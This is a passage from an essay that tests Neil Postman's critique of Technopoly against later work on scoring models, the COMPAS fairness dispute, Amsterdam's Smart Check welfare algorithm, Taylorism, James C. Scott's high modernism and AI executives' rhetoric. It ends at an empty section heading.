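In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2016) identifies three marks of harmful scoring models: opacity, scale and damage. An opaque model's workings are hidden from the people it scores, often because a company owns it. A model has scale when it judges very many people, and it does damage when it makes their lives worse. According to Scientific American's review of the book, such models are presented as measuring traits such as teacher quality, creditworthiness and the risk of reoffending, and they often keep poor people poor.

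The opacity O'Neil describes and the invisibility Postman describes need different remedies, though they sound alike. A court could order a company to reveal a secret formula. Disclosure would achieve little with the fifteen-week course or the IQ test, because they are already in plain view and people have stopped noticing them.

O'Neil's main addition is a way of telling bad models from good ones. Postman mostly asks whether statistics belong in a field at all, while O'Neil accepts that models can be useful and asks who gets hurt and whether anybody checks the results. One of her cases is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher whom the Washington school district dismissed in 2011 after a model gave her a low score for her pupils' progress, although her principal and the pupils' parents thought highly of her. A school in Virginia soon hired her. The district could not learn from this because it did not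 follow up the teachers it had dismissed. Scores can also help cause what they predict. If employers turn down applicants with poor credit records, those applicants fall further behind with their bills, and their records get worse.

Scale makes such errors harder to escape, because a principal with poor judgement affects one school, while a popular model can shut the same person out everywhere. But the marks are matters of degree, and none of them shows whether a model is better or worse than what it replaced. A secret, harmful and widely used score could still do less damage than the officials who previously made the decisions.

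### Two measures of fairness

The models in O'Neil's book include recidivism scores, which estimate whether someone will offend again. In *ProPublica report* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe, she welcomed *Machine Bias* the day after it appeared. *Machine Bias* set off a long dispute over what it means for a score to be fair.

ProPublica had investigated COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, which the defendants answer themselves or staff fill in from criminal records. Some ask whether a parent ever went to prison or how often the defendant got into fights at school. None asks about race. The reporters obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, had given to over 7,000 people after their arrests in 2013 and 2014, then looked up who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of the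 Black ones as higher risk, but only 23.5 per cent of the white ones. Among those who did, it had rated 47.7 per cent of the white defendants as low risk, but only 28.0 per cent of the Black ones.

Northpointe replied that a rating meant much the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own technical account, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), supports this. It reports that, among defendants predicted to reoffend, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants did so.

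Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two results go together, using this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags.
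- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

The identity follows from arithmetic, as an example shows. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 40 per cent, a score with a PPV and TPR of 0.6 flags 240 of the 400 people who will reoffend. Because those 240 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, the score flags 400 people in total, 160 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 160 out of the 600 who will not reoffend, or about 27 per cent. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 20 per cent, the same score flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and 80 of the other 800 people, so the false positive rate is 10 per cent.

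A flag is right equally often in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each, yet someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Making the false positive rates equal would make the groups unequal on another measure. If, in each group, the score still caught 60 per cent of reoffenders but wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of the others, a flag would be right 80 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second.

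Chouldechova gives base rates for the COMPAS data of 51 per cent for Black and 39 per cent for white defendants. With PPV and TPR again at 0.6, the identity gives false positive rates of about 42 and 26 per cent. The difference in base rates would therefore produce most of the gap that ProPublica found even if COMPAS had equal PPV and TPR for both races. This does not make the gap harmless, because a judge may care most about how often a flag is right, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept and not a statistical one. Postman could have said the same, but it took algebra to show that the courts had to choose between flags that were equally reliable for both races and equal error rates.

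Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in ProPublica's data processing that inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it lowers the base rates and the positive predictive value but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The base rate counts new arrests or charges rather than crimes, and police may arrest Black people more readily than white people who behave in the same way. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, therefore argue that rules which even out a model's errors need not make it worse at predicting actual crime, and may even make it better at predicting violent crime. They also find that models like COMPAS worsen the racial bias already in the data, though they studied models of the same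 general kind because Northpointe never released its exact formula. Their argument is limited by their own premise that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. If so, it is hard to measure how well any model predicts crime, including a fairer one.

The conflict is often milder in practice than the algebra suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compares new models with RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use. The researchers searched among simple models that fitted the data almost equally well and found one whose error rates differed by no more than 5 per cent between any two subgroups. Such models were about as accurate as a more complicated one. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that both kinds of fairness can hold together if people change their behaviour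 in response to the rule. By the identity, an imperfect score can meet both conditions only if the groups end up with the same base rate. A court would need to know a great deal about how defendants respond to scores before it could use the result.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on a welfare score in 2019 and tried to avoid most of the mistakes described so far. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the project. Most of the figures are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

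Caseworkers in Amsterdam screened every application for benefits and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and sent any that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city also chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, and gave journalists the code when they asked.

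The designers trained the model to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", using labels from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff had applied this label subjectively. More than half of those cases carried it, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of ordinary applicants.

The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, and how differently depended on the measure:

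| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. To spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly, the city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. The designers reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the opposite among those that had not deserved it. This removed most of the gap on the chosen measure but widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong. Full-time parents, whom the model had already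 wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse after the change. The city had not checked for bias against them.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before adopting a model. The caseworkers were biased too, in roughly the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, a panel of welfare recipients and advocates, had called for the project to stop. It thought scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city still ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model during 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch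 nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In late November the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

### Did the testing work?

Smart Check is fairly good evidence for the value of careful testing. The city found the fault within months, before the model had scored many people, and acted on it. In Rotterdam, by contrast, a welfare score ran for about three years before journalists exposed its bias against migrant mothers.

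The tests before the launch were much less useful. They had shown that the model was fair and 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, but neither result held up in the pilot. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, since 1,600 applications leave small numbers in each group. If the city had relied on laboratory tests alone, it would have put a faulty model into service as a fair one. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claims that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the caseworkers do and judges applications better. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025, and it does not mention the pilot's results.

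Postman's claim that scores misdescribe people is harder to judge from this case. The testers compared the model's results with the verdicts of city investigators, and the model had learned from similar verdicts. If the investigators interpreted "investigation-worthy" inconsistently, the tests would not have shown it. The tests also could not resolve the Participation Council's objection, which would have applied even if the errors had fallen equally on everyone.

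van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, propose a check that is closer to Postman's advice to ask where a technique came from. They compare the indicators in Rotterdam's model, which used 315 variables, with the history of Dutch ideas about deserving and undeserving mothers. Some of the variables concerned language courses, household composition and past partners. They argue that this reading could have exposed the bias before the city ever used the model. It probably would have in Rotterdam. But Amsterdam had already removed most variables of that sort and still got a biased model, so it needed the counting as well.

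The counting in Amsterdam also showed that the caseworkers were biased, which nobody had measured before the city tried to replace them. Postman's account leaves little room for such a finding. He wrote that statistics tend to bury what matters, although he allowed that figures on prison and school spending could reveal an injustice. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that by ending the pilot, the city was choosing to go back to those caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

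## The faith in technical order

Amsterdam tried to have a model do its caseworkers' screening, hoping that calculation would do better than judgement. Postman thought Americans had learned this hope from factory management, above all from Frederick W. Taylor.

### Taylor's system

Taylor's best-known example, in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), is a gang of labourers at the Bethlehem steelworks in Pennsylvania who carried iron bars up a plank into railway wagons. Each man loaded about 12½ tons a day. Taylor calculated that a good worker could load 47 or 48 if he spent 57 per cent of the day without a load. A supervisor with a watch then told one labourer, whom Taylor calls Schmidt, when to lift, when to walk and when to sit down. According to Taylor, Schmidt then loaded 47½ tons a day, and his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians who later examined the company's records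 found that Taylor had embellished the story.

Postman reads Taylor's book as putting efficiency first, trusting calculation over judgement and dismissing whatever nobody can measure. He also finds in it the beliefs that judgement cannot be trusted because it is lax, ambiguous and needlessly complicated, that subjectivity gets in the way of clear thinking, and that experts should guide the affairs of citizens.

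Schmidt's case shows why the beliefs are attractive. Everyone at the steelworks could agree on what a ton was, and the watch may well have been a better guide to rest than the man's own sense of when he was tired. Problems arise when people apply the same method to a sermon or a lesson, where they don't agree on what to count. Taylor's followers tried his principles in the armed forces, the law, the home, the church and schools. Postman excuses Taylor himself, saying he devised the system only for industry and wanted it to bring higher wages and shorter hours. This seems too generous, because Taylor wrote in his introduction that the principles apply "with equal force to all social activities", and his examples include homes, churches and universities.

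Postman gives four reasons why Technopoly arose first in America. Americans tended to equate the new with the better, as Tocqueville had noticed in the nineteenth century. Industrialists such as Ford and Carnegie let nothing from the past stand in their way. Technology brought comfort and speed so reliably that people saw little need for other sources of satisfaction. Thinkers from Darwin to Freud had weakened older beliefs, while technologies such as aeroplanes and antibiotics clearly worked.

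Postman's evidence that Taylor's beliefs still govern American institutions is weak, since he mostly infers them from what people do. Few officials would say that calculation is better than judgement in every respect. Amsterdam tested its model against its caseworkers and went back to the caseworkers when the model did no better, which an institution that really believed this would not have done. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people with a number usually have to explain themselves less than people with only an opinion.

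### Scientism

Postman devotes a chapter to what he calls scientism, by which he means three linked ideas:

1. The methods of the natural sciences can be applied to human behaviour.
2. Social science produces principles for organising society rationally and humanely.
3. Faith in science can serve as a complete system of belief, which gives people meaning, morality and even a sense of immortality.

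Postman traces the first two to the École Polytechnique, founded in Paris in 1794, and to people connected with it, such as Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte.

Postman argues against the first idea with a distinction from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Processes, such as ice melting, follow laws of nature, while practices, such as forming a government, come from human decisions. A blink is a process and a wink is a practice, so the physiology of the eyelid cannot explain why somebody winked. Postman also cites Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory be open to refutation, and says that experiments almost never refute theories in social science. He concludes that social researchers are storytellers. Alfred Kinsey, who interviewed thousands of women about their sexual lives, told a story in statistics, as D. H. Lawrence told one in a novel, although Kinsey had to respect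 what his interviewees said.

One of Postman's examples counts against him here. Before Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, he asked a group of psychiatrists how many people would go on when told to. They guessed far too low. Postman uses this to mock psychiatrists, but the experiment also showed that a belief about human behaviour was false. Social scientists have since refuted a good deal of their own work. In 2015 a large team repeated 100 published psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in only about 36 per cent of them. This supports Postman's low opinion of the findings, but it also shows that people can test them.

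Postman is more persuasive about the third idea, which concerns authority. He quotes President Reagan's view that abortion was wrong but that science should decide when a fetus enters life. Scientific research can establish when a heart begins to beat, but not which stage of development gives a fetus a right to protection. Postman also complains that it was not enough to tell American courts that segregated schools were immoral, and that somebody had to produce test results showing harm to Black children. If a later study found no harm, segregation would be just as wrong, but its opponents would have lost their evidence. Postman says people in such cases are looking for "the authority of procedures".

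### Scott's forest

The political scientist James C. Scott described a similar faith in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), published six years after *Technopoly*. He called it high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society by scientific and technical planning. Neither book depends on the comparison between Scott and Postman.

Scott begins with forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue the state's forests would yield. Villagers used the same forests for grazing, firewood, food and medicines, but the officials were interested in timber. In one method, assistants walked through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and drove a nail of the matching colour into every trunk. They counted the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot held, and tables based on a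 standard tree converted the count into a volume of wood.

The foresters then changed the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of one age, often of one species, in straight rows. Norway spruce became the favourite because it grew fast and sold well. Officials could now predict the yield without leaving their offices, and crews with little experience could do the work.

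For most of a century the scheme did what the officials wanted, although the villagers lost their grazing and firewood at the start. The second generation of spruce then grew much worse than the first, and Scott cites an estimate of losses of 20 to 30 per cent. The first crop had grown on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The clearing had also removed insects, birds and dead wood that kept the forest healthy, and storms and pests did more damage to identical trees. Foresters tried to repair this with nesting boxes and ant colonies.

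The example illustrates what Scott calls legibility, the simplification of people and places into records that an administration can read. States did the same to people when they imposed permanent surnames so they could tax individuals. Legibility can serve almost any purpose. A health department needs to know where people live before it can vaccinate them. Scott also reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistical office made in 1941, under German occupation, with a dot for every ten Jewish residents.

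Scott contrasts two kinds of knowledge, which he calls by the Greek words techne and metis. Techne consists of explicit rules that anyone can write down and teach. Metis is practical local knowledge, which people acquire "only by long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks". For example, Native Americans are said to have told European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac's fixed date is more precise, but it is right only for one place in an average year, whereas oak leaves come out later when the spring is cold.

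### When schemes turn disastrous

Scott does not think that planning always ends badly. He argues that the worst disasters of the twentieth century needed four conditions together:

1. An administration has made society legible enough to reorder it.
2. The people in charge hold a high-modernist ideology.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to use force to carry out the plan.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

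Soviet collectivisation met all four of Scott's conditions. Officials had production targets and a faith in large mechanised farms, the state sent armed men to seize grain, and the villages had already been through war, revolution and famine. Amsterdam's welfare score met the first condition and perhaps a little of the second. The city did not want to force it through, a council of welfare recipients objected, and journalists could read the code. The pilot failed without doing much harm, which is roughly what his account would predict.

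### A planning state or a believing culture

Scott and Postman both discuss Taylor but draw different lessons from him. Taylor wanted managers to collect the knowledge workmen carried in their heads and reduce it to rules. Scott argues that this destroyed metis, the workers' practical knowledge, and moved control of the work from them to their managers. Postman hardly mentions control of the workshop. He is concerned that people outside it came to believe a system could do their thinking.

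The same difference appears in whom they blame. Scott blames states that plan and have the power to ignore objections. The United States, the only Technopoly Postman identified, was a democracy with lively churches, unions and newspapers. It therefore lacked Scott's third and fourth conditions and, on his account, should have been fairly safe. Postman would reply that Technopoly makes rival beliefs invisible without banning them, an idea he took from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. If so, a free society could give up its defences without being forced to.

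Scott's account has much better evidence for catastrophes, since collectivisation killed millions and nothing in *Technopoly* is comparable. Postman's account is more useful for ordinary failures in democracies. American hospitals used cost as a stand-in for illness for years, though nobody forced them to, because it seemed a sensible measure and few people asked about it.

Scott and Postman also defend different things. Scott trusts what farmers, craftsmen and sailors learn from practice. Postman wants shared narratives, such as those of religion or the nation, and institutions strong enough to pass them on. Such institutions can conflict with local practice. Scott counts imposing an official language among the state's simplifications, and schools did much of this, often by punishing children who spoke anything else. But a farmer's knowledge of one valley cannot determine what a country's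 schools should teach, and Scott offers little guidance on that question.

### Classifying people with machine learning

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, the social scientists Farrell and Fourcade (2023) extend Scott's argument to software. They use "high-tech modernism" to mean organising social, economic and political life with machine learning. They think it combines bureaucracy with the market, because it sorts people into categories, as bureaucracies do, and adjusts itself, as prices do.

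A bureaucracy's forms sort people into a few broad categories, such as married or unemployed, and leave out other details about them. A machine-learning system discards much less, and can produce very narrow categories from patterns in the data. Netflix, for example, places viewers in more than two thousand "microcommunities", and what a viewer watches next can move them to another group or change the groups themselves. Many of these categories have no name and would make little sense to the people in them.

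Farrell and Fourcade are mainly concerned with feedback. People who know how an office has classified them can accept the label, dispute it or organise against it, and officials sometimes change the category as a result. Their example is American credit. Until the 1970s, lenders openly judged applicants by sex, race and marital status, and refused loans in poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods, a pattern anyone could see on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, which were harder for groups to contest. Machine learning later added weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

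Suppose a lender's model turns down people whose phone batteries are often nearly empty. The model gets feedback, since the lender updates it as borrowers repay or default. But the people it turned down do not know they belong to a group, so they cannot find one another, and the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. A system like this may be corrected constantly without any of the corrections coming from the people it sorts.

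Farrell and Fourcade give examples rather than measurements, so they don't establish how often this happens. A contrasting case from England also fits their argument. In August 2020, after A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, a statistical formula that relied on each school's past results lowered about 40 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed. Pupils knew which school they attended and could compare grades with their friends, and the government dropped the formula within four days of the results.

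Postman thought Technopoly would hand authority to experts, but Farrell and Fourcade see algorithms undermining experts, including radiologists and journalists, in the name of what users click on. Companies still set the algorithms' aims, though users see only a feed that seems to reflect their own wishes. This hidden hierarchy is an important correction to Postman, who described authorities that people could see.

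### Janeway's reply

The economist and venture investor Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, finds the idea powerful but proposes several limits and additions. He suggests that it describes the capitalist West, where decades of free-market policy had weakened the state. A Chinese or Russian version would need a different analysis. This matters for the comparison with Scott because an authoritarian state that used these tools could bring back Scott's third and fourth conditions.

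Janeway also thinks machine learning is weaker than the essay implies. As a data set grows, the number of accidental correlations in it grows much faster, so correlations that reflect a cause get harder to find. Even a real pattern has meaning only in the context that produced it. The objection is reasonable for credit scores based on phone battery data, though a lender who only wants to predict defaults may not care about causes.

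His second addition is work, which leads back to Taylor. Factories in the first industrial revolution made workers clock on and off, and the assembly line later divided their tasks into fragments. Software now directs drivers, couriers and people in call centres and warehouses, and machine learning is automating routine tasks in better-paid jobs. The software that directs workers is a fairly direct successor to Schmidt's supervisor with a watch, and a better example of Taylor's survival than most of Postman's.

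Finally, Janeway asks whether society might be pushing back. The economic historian Karl Polanyi described a "double movement", in which the spread of markets provokes demands for protection from them. Janeway points to labour organisers at Amazon and Starbucks, the revival of antitrust law, and the regulators who caught up with Uber and Airbnb. He ends with more hope than prediction, saying it would be "pretty to think so".

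### What high modernism achieved

Farrell has also defended what Scott attacked. In *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written after Scott's death, Farrell (2024) says that standards and categories supported great public projects and enormous gains in market efficiency, and that we could not live acceptable lives without them. Scott somewhat grudgingly accepted this too. Grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago is an example. Once merchants had sorted wheat into standard grades, a buyer could order it from hundreds of miles away without seeing it, but buyers also shaped the grades to suit themselves at the farmers' expense.

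Farrell mainly criticizes Scott for never offering a convincing alternative. Few people, including few peasants, want to return to a society run on peasant knowledge. Farrell quotes the economist Suresh Naidu, who would build high modernism "better and different", for instance by putting fairness into the design of algorithms. Repairing the hospital software by replacing cost with a mixture of cost and health is a small success of this kind.

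Farrell leaves open how to classify large language models. They are not techne, because they do not follow written rules, and not quite metis, because they have no practical experience of their own in a particular place. A language model can repeat the advice about oak leaves because somebody wrote it down. Whether it could advise on a particular field probably depends on how much the farmer tells it.

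### The executives' case

The people who build these models have explained at length why they think the technology will be good for society. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress. He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, and says that with good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". Faster science would raise living standards, and AI would speed up research on AI itself. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he argues that people found new work after the industrial revolution, and that a much richer society could afford policies that are out of reach now.

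Altman puts two conditions on this. Developers must first solve alignment, which means ensuring that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. Then access to AI must be cheap and widespread, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. Farrell and Fourcade would agree with his example of misaligned AI, the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling against their longer-term wishes.

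Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, is more anxious. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and doubts that our institutions are mature enough for it. He bases his forecast on more than a decade in which models improved predictably as developers gave them more computing power and training, though he says the trend may not continue. Models that had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He favours voluntary action by companies and a few simple rules because he thinks regulation often backfires, but he would accept much stronger measures if there were clearer evidence of danger.

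Neither Altman nor Amodei holds Taylor's beliefs in the form Postman gives them. Altman thinks people will keep caring far more about one another than about machines, and Amodei worries about institutions almost as much as Postman did. Altman comes closest to Postman's target when he treats intelligence as what the world is short of. He is right about a disease that nobody knows how to cure, but his argument is weaker for hunger in India in 2003, when the government had the grain and knew who was hungry but lacked the "good governance" that Altman mentions in brackets.

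### Studies of how executives write

Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) studies 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve complex social problems, an idea close to Postman's Technopoly. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences as for or against the doctrine and gave some labels double weight. He then scored each text by subtracting its total against the doctrine from its total for it, adjusting for length.

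The scores varied widely. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged a risk and then justified it or offered an answer favourable to technology. The exception, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no concerns. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time, mostly after the launch of ChatGPT. Google's Sundar Pichai, for example, went from a slightly critical article about regulation in 2020 to a strongly favourable one in 2025.

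Pérez-Urbina's scoring counts a refutation of a critic as a point for the doctrine even when the refutation is correct, so an executive who corrected a false claim about AI would look more doctrinaire. The scores are a reasonable guide to an author's attitude, but they cannot show that anyone's trust in technology is excessive.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, closely read two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and found the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each writer distances himself from hype before making sweeping predictions, presents advanced AI as the next step in human history, mentions risks without tempering his optimism, and implies that companies like his own are necessary. Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", for example, reduces years of investment and disputed choices to a simple fact. Barkett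 concludes that the moves come at least partly from the companies' position, since two rivals with different personalities would otherwise have tried to sound different.

The two studies agree about Altman's essay but disagree about Amodei's. Barkett thinks Amodei presents AI as inevitable. Pérez-Urbina classes the essay as the milder "benign techno-optimism", partly because writers of this type dispute the idea that technology drives progress by itself. Amodei's words allow both readings, since he says humanity was heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

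Barkett's method also has trouble with the test that Postman took from Popper. Barkett treats mentioning risks as a way of absorbing them, and not mentioning one's company as a way of making it seem indispensable. It is hard to think of an optimistic essay that would not show the pattern. A comparison with essays by optimists outside the industry would help, because it might show that these moves belong to optimism in general. Barkett acknowledges that he has no evidence of how readers respond.

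*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, offers a little evidence about listeners. Altman told senators that his company could either release its systems gradually, giving people time to adjust, or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. The researchers point out that this leaves out other choices, such as not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal reasoned that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible because it was unstoppable. He may have believed this already, so the hearings do not show that he learned it from the witnesses. But a legislator who believes it has little reason to consider slowing the technology down, and this is the kind of effect Postman feared when he said people come to take a technology for part of nature.

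Executives have since shifted on this point. In March 2023, 18 of the 19 leaders on Pérez-Urbina's original list did not sign an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development on 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. People who thought no one could control the pace would have had no reason to do this. The shift also counts against Barkett's view that a company's position largely determines what its leader says, unless that position had changed. ABC News reported that concern about AI escaping human control had grown in the days around the announcement, and Amodei had written in January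 that such evidence could justify stronger action.

Agreeing to slow down is very different from asking whether to build the systems at all, which Postman regarded as the first question about any technology. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) described a split in the industry over slowing down, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that a slowdown would be harder to carry out than to endorse.

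## Databases and who gains power from them

Executives who argue about how fast to build AI mostly say that everybody will eventually gain from it. Postman distrusted such promises. He had already argued in his Stuttgart speech that the winners from a technology try to win over the losers, an idea that later became the second of his five. In that speech he counted most of the conference's speakers among the winners.

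Postman drew partly on the Canadian scholar Harold Innis, who held that the people who control an important technology form a "knowledge monopoly" and gain power over everyone else. In *Technopoly*, Postman pictures the loser as a blacksmith who praises the motor car because he thinks it will bring him more work. He counts large organisations as the winners from computers and most working people as the losers. He says the losers are easier to track, face more examinations, are "increasingly mystified" by decisions about them, and make easy targets for advertisers and political organisations.

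Postman did not think the winners had planned this. He pointed out that Gutenberg was a devoted Christian who expected his press to serve the Roman Church, but it helped Luther break the Church's monopoly.

### Which claims held up

The claim about tracking came true quickly. In *Privacy and Power*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2001) gives several examples from around the end of the 1990s. General Electric sent its shareholders a supposedly anonymous survey, but coded the return envelopes so that it could match the answers to names. Manufacturers enclosed registration cards full of lifestyle questions with their products. Buyers often thought the warranty depended on filling them in, but many of the cards went to a marketing company in Denver that held information on more than 20 million people. The magazine publisher Condé Nast sent out a booklet of 700 questions, some of them about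 health, and almost 400,000 people answered. Phones now collect far more information than these surveys and cards did, without anyone filling in a form.

Postman wrote "tracked and controlled" as if tracking and control went together. A publisher that knows a reader's hobbies can send better-targeted advertisements, but the reader can throw them away. An office that decides whether somebody gets a benefit or a licence has much more control over that person, even if it knows less about them.

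There is good evidence that examinations have increased, at least for people who claim benefits. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia use AI to detect benefit fraud, and that the Danish and French systems treated nationality or a low income as a sign of risk. Software can check every claimant every month, which would be impractical for a team of inspectors. It is less clear whether these examinations are worse than the old ones. In the 1960s, American welfare officials raided the homes of single mothers at night to look for signs of a man. Postman does not compare the two. Scoring can also be meant to reduce inspections, as it was with Amsterdam's Smart Check.

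*The Black Box Society* (2015), by the American law professor Frank Pasquale, examines these mystifying decisions. A black box can be a recorder, like the one in an aeroplane, or a device whose workings nobody can see. Pasquale argues that companies in credit, internet search and finance are both, because they record people constantly and hide how they use the records. They do this through ordinary secrecy and trade-secret law, and they can also bury an investigator in millions of pages of documents. Postman treated the glut of information as something that happened to institutions and overlooked the possibility that they might create one on purpose.

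Postman's word "increasingly" is only partly right. Americans gained a general legal right to know what was in their credit files in 1970, about twenty years before he spoke. In a government study published in 2013, about one person in five found an error that a credit bureau then corrected. But the general-purpose credit score, which uses a secret formula to turn a file into one number, had only appeared in 1989. People could therefore learn more about their files than before, but how lenders used those files became harder to follow.

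Postman counted schoolteachers among the losers from television, which he thought would probably make them obsolete in the long run. His prediction has so far been wrong, as the number of public school teachers in the United States rose from about 2.4 million in 1990 to about 3.2 million in 2020.

### What ordinary users gained

Postman also said that the losers get almost nothing they need. Eighteen years after the speech, Quiet Babylon's blog post *The Prediction is that People Forget* called this a failure of imagination. Postman had asked people to want less information, when he could have asked for better ways to organise it. Others built them, and the post lists Google, Wikipedia and cheap laptops among the results. It also turns Postman's favourite story against him, since he said that the monks who invented the clock could not foresee who would gain from it, yet he foresaw gains from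 computers only for large institutions.

The post is one man's opinion, but some measurements support it. Kerala fishermen's profits, for example, rose after mobile phones arrived. In survey experiments published in 2019, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various online services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines and $8,400 for email. The choices were mostly hypothetical, so the amounts are rough, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that computers gave ordinary people almost nothing they needed.

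In *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*, the social scientists Törnberg and Uitermark describe how Wikipedia and the original Couchsurfing, through which travellers stayed in strangers' homes for free, later suggested that large numbers of people could organise themselves without a company or a state. Investors then found that a platform's owner could set the rules under which people met and adjust them to increase advertising revenue. The billions of people who use Facebook for their own purposes supply Meta with the content and attention it sells.

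People can therefore gain from a service and lose power to its owner at the same time. A driver who uses a free map gets home sooner, but the company that runs the map learns where the driver lives, works and shops. Postman's division of people into winners and losers mixes up these two effects. He was mostly wrong that computers left people worse off than before, but largely right that computers weakened them in relation to institutions.

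### Josef K.

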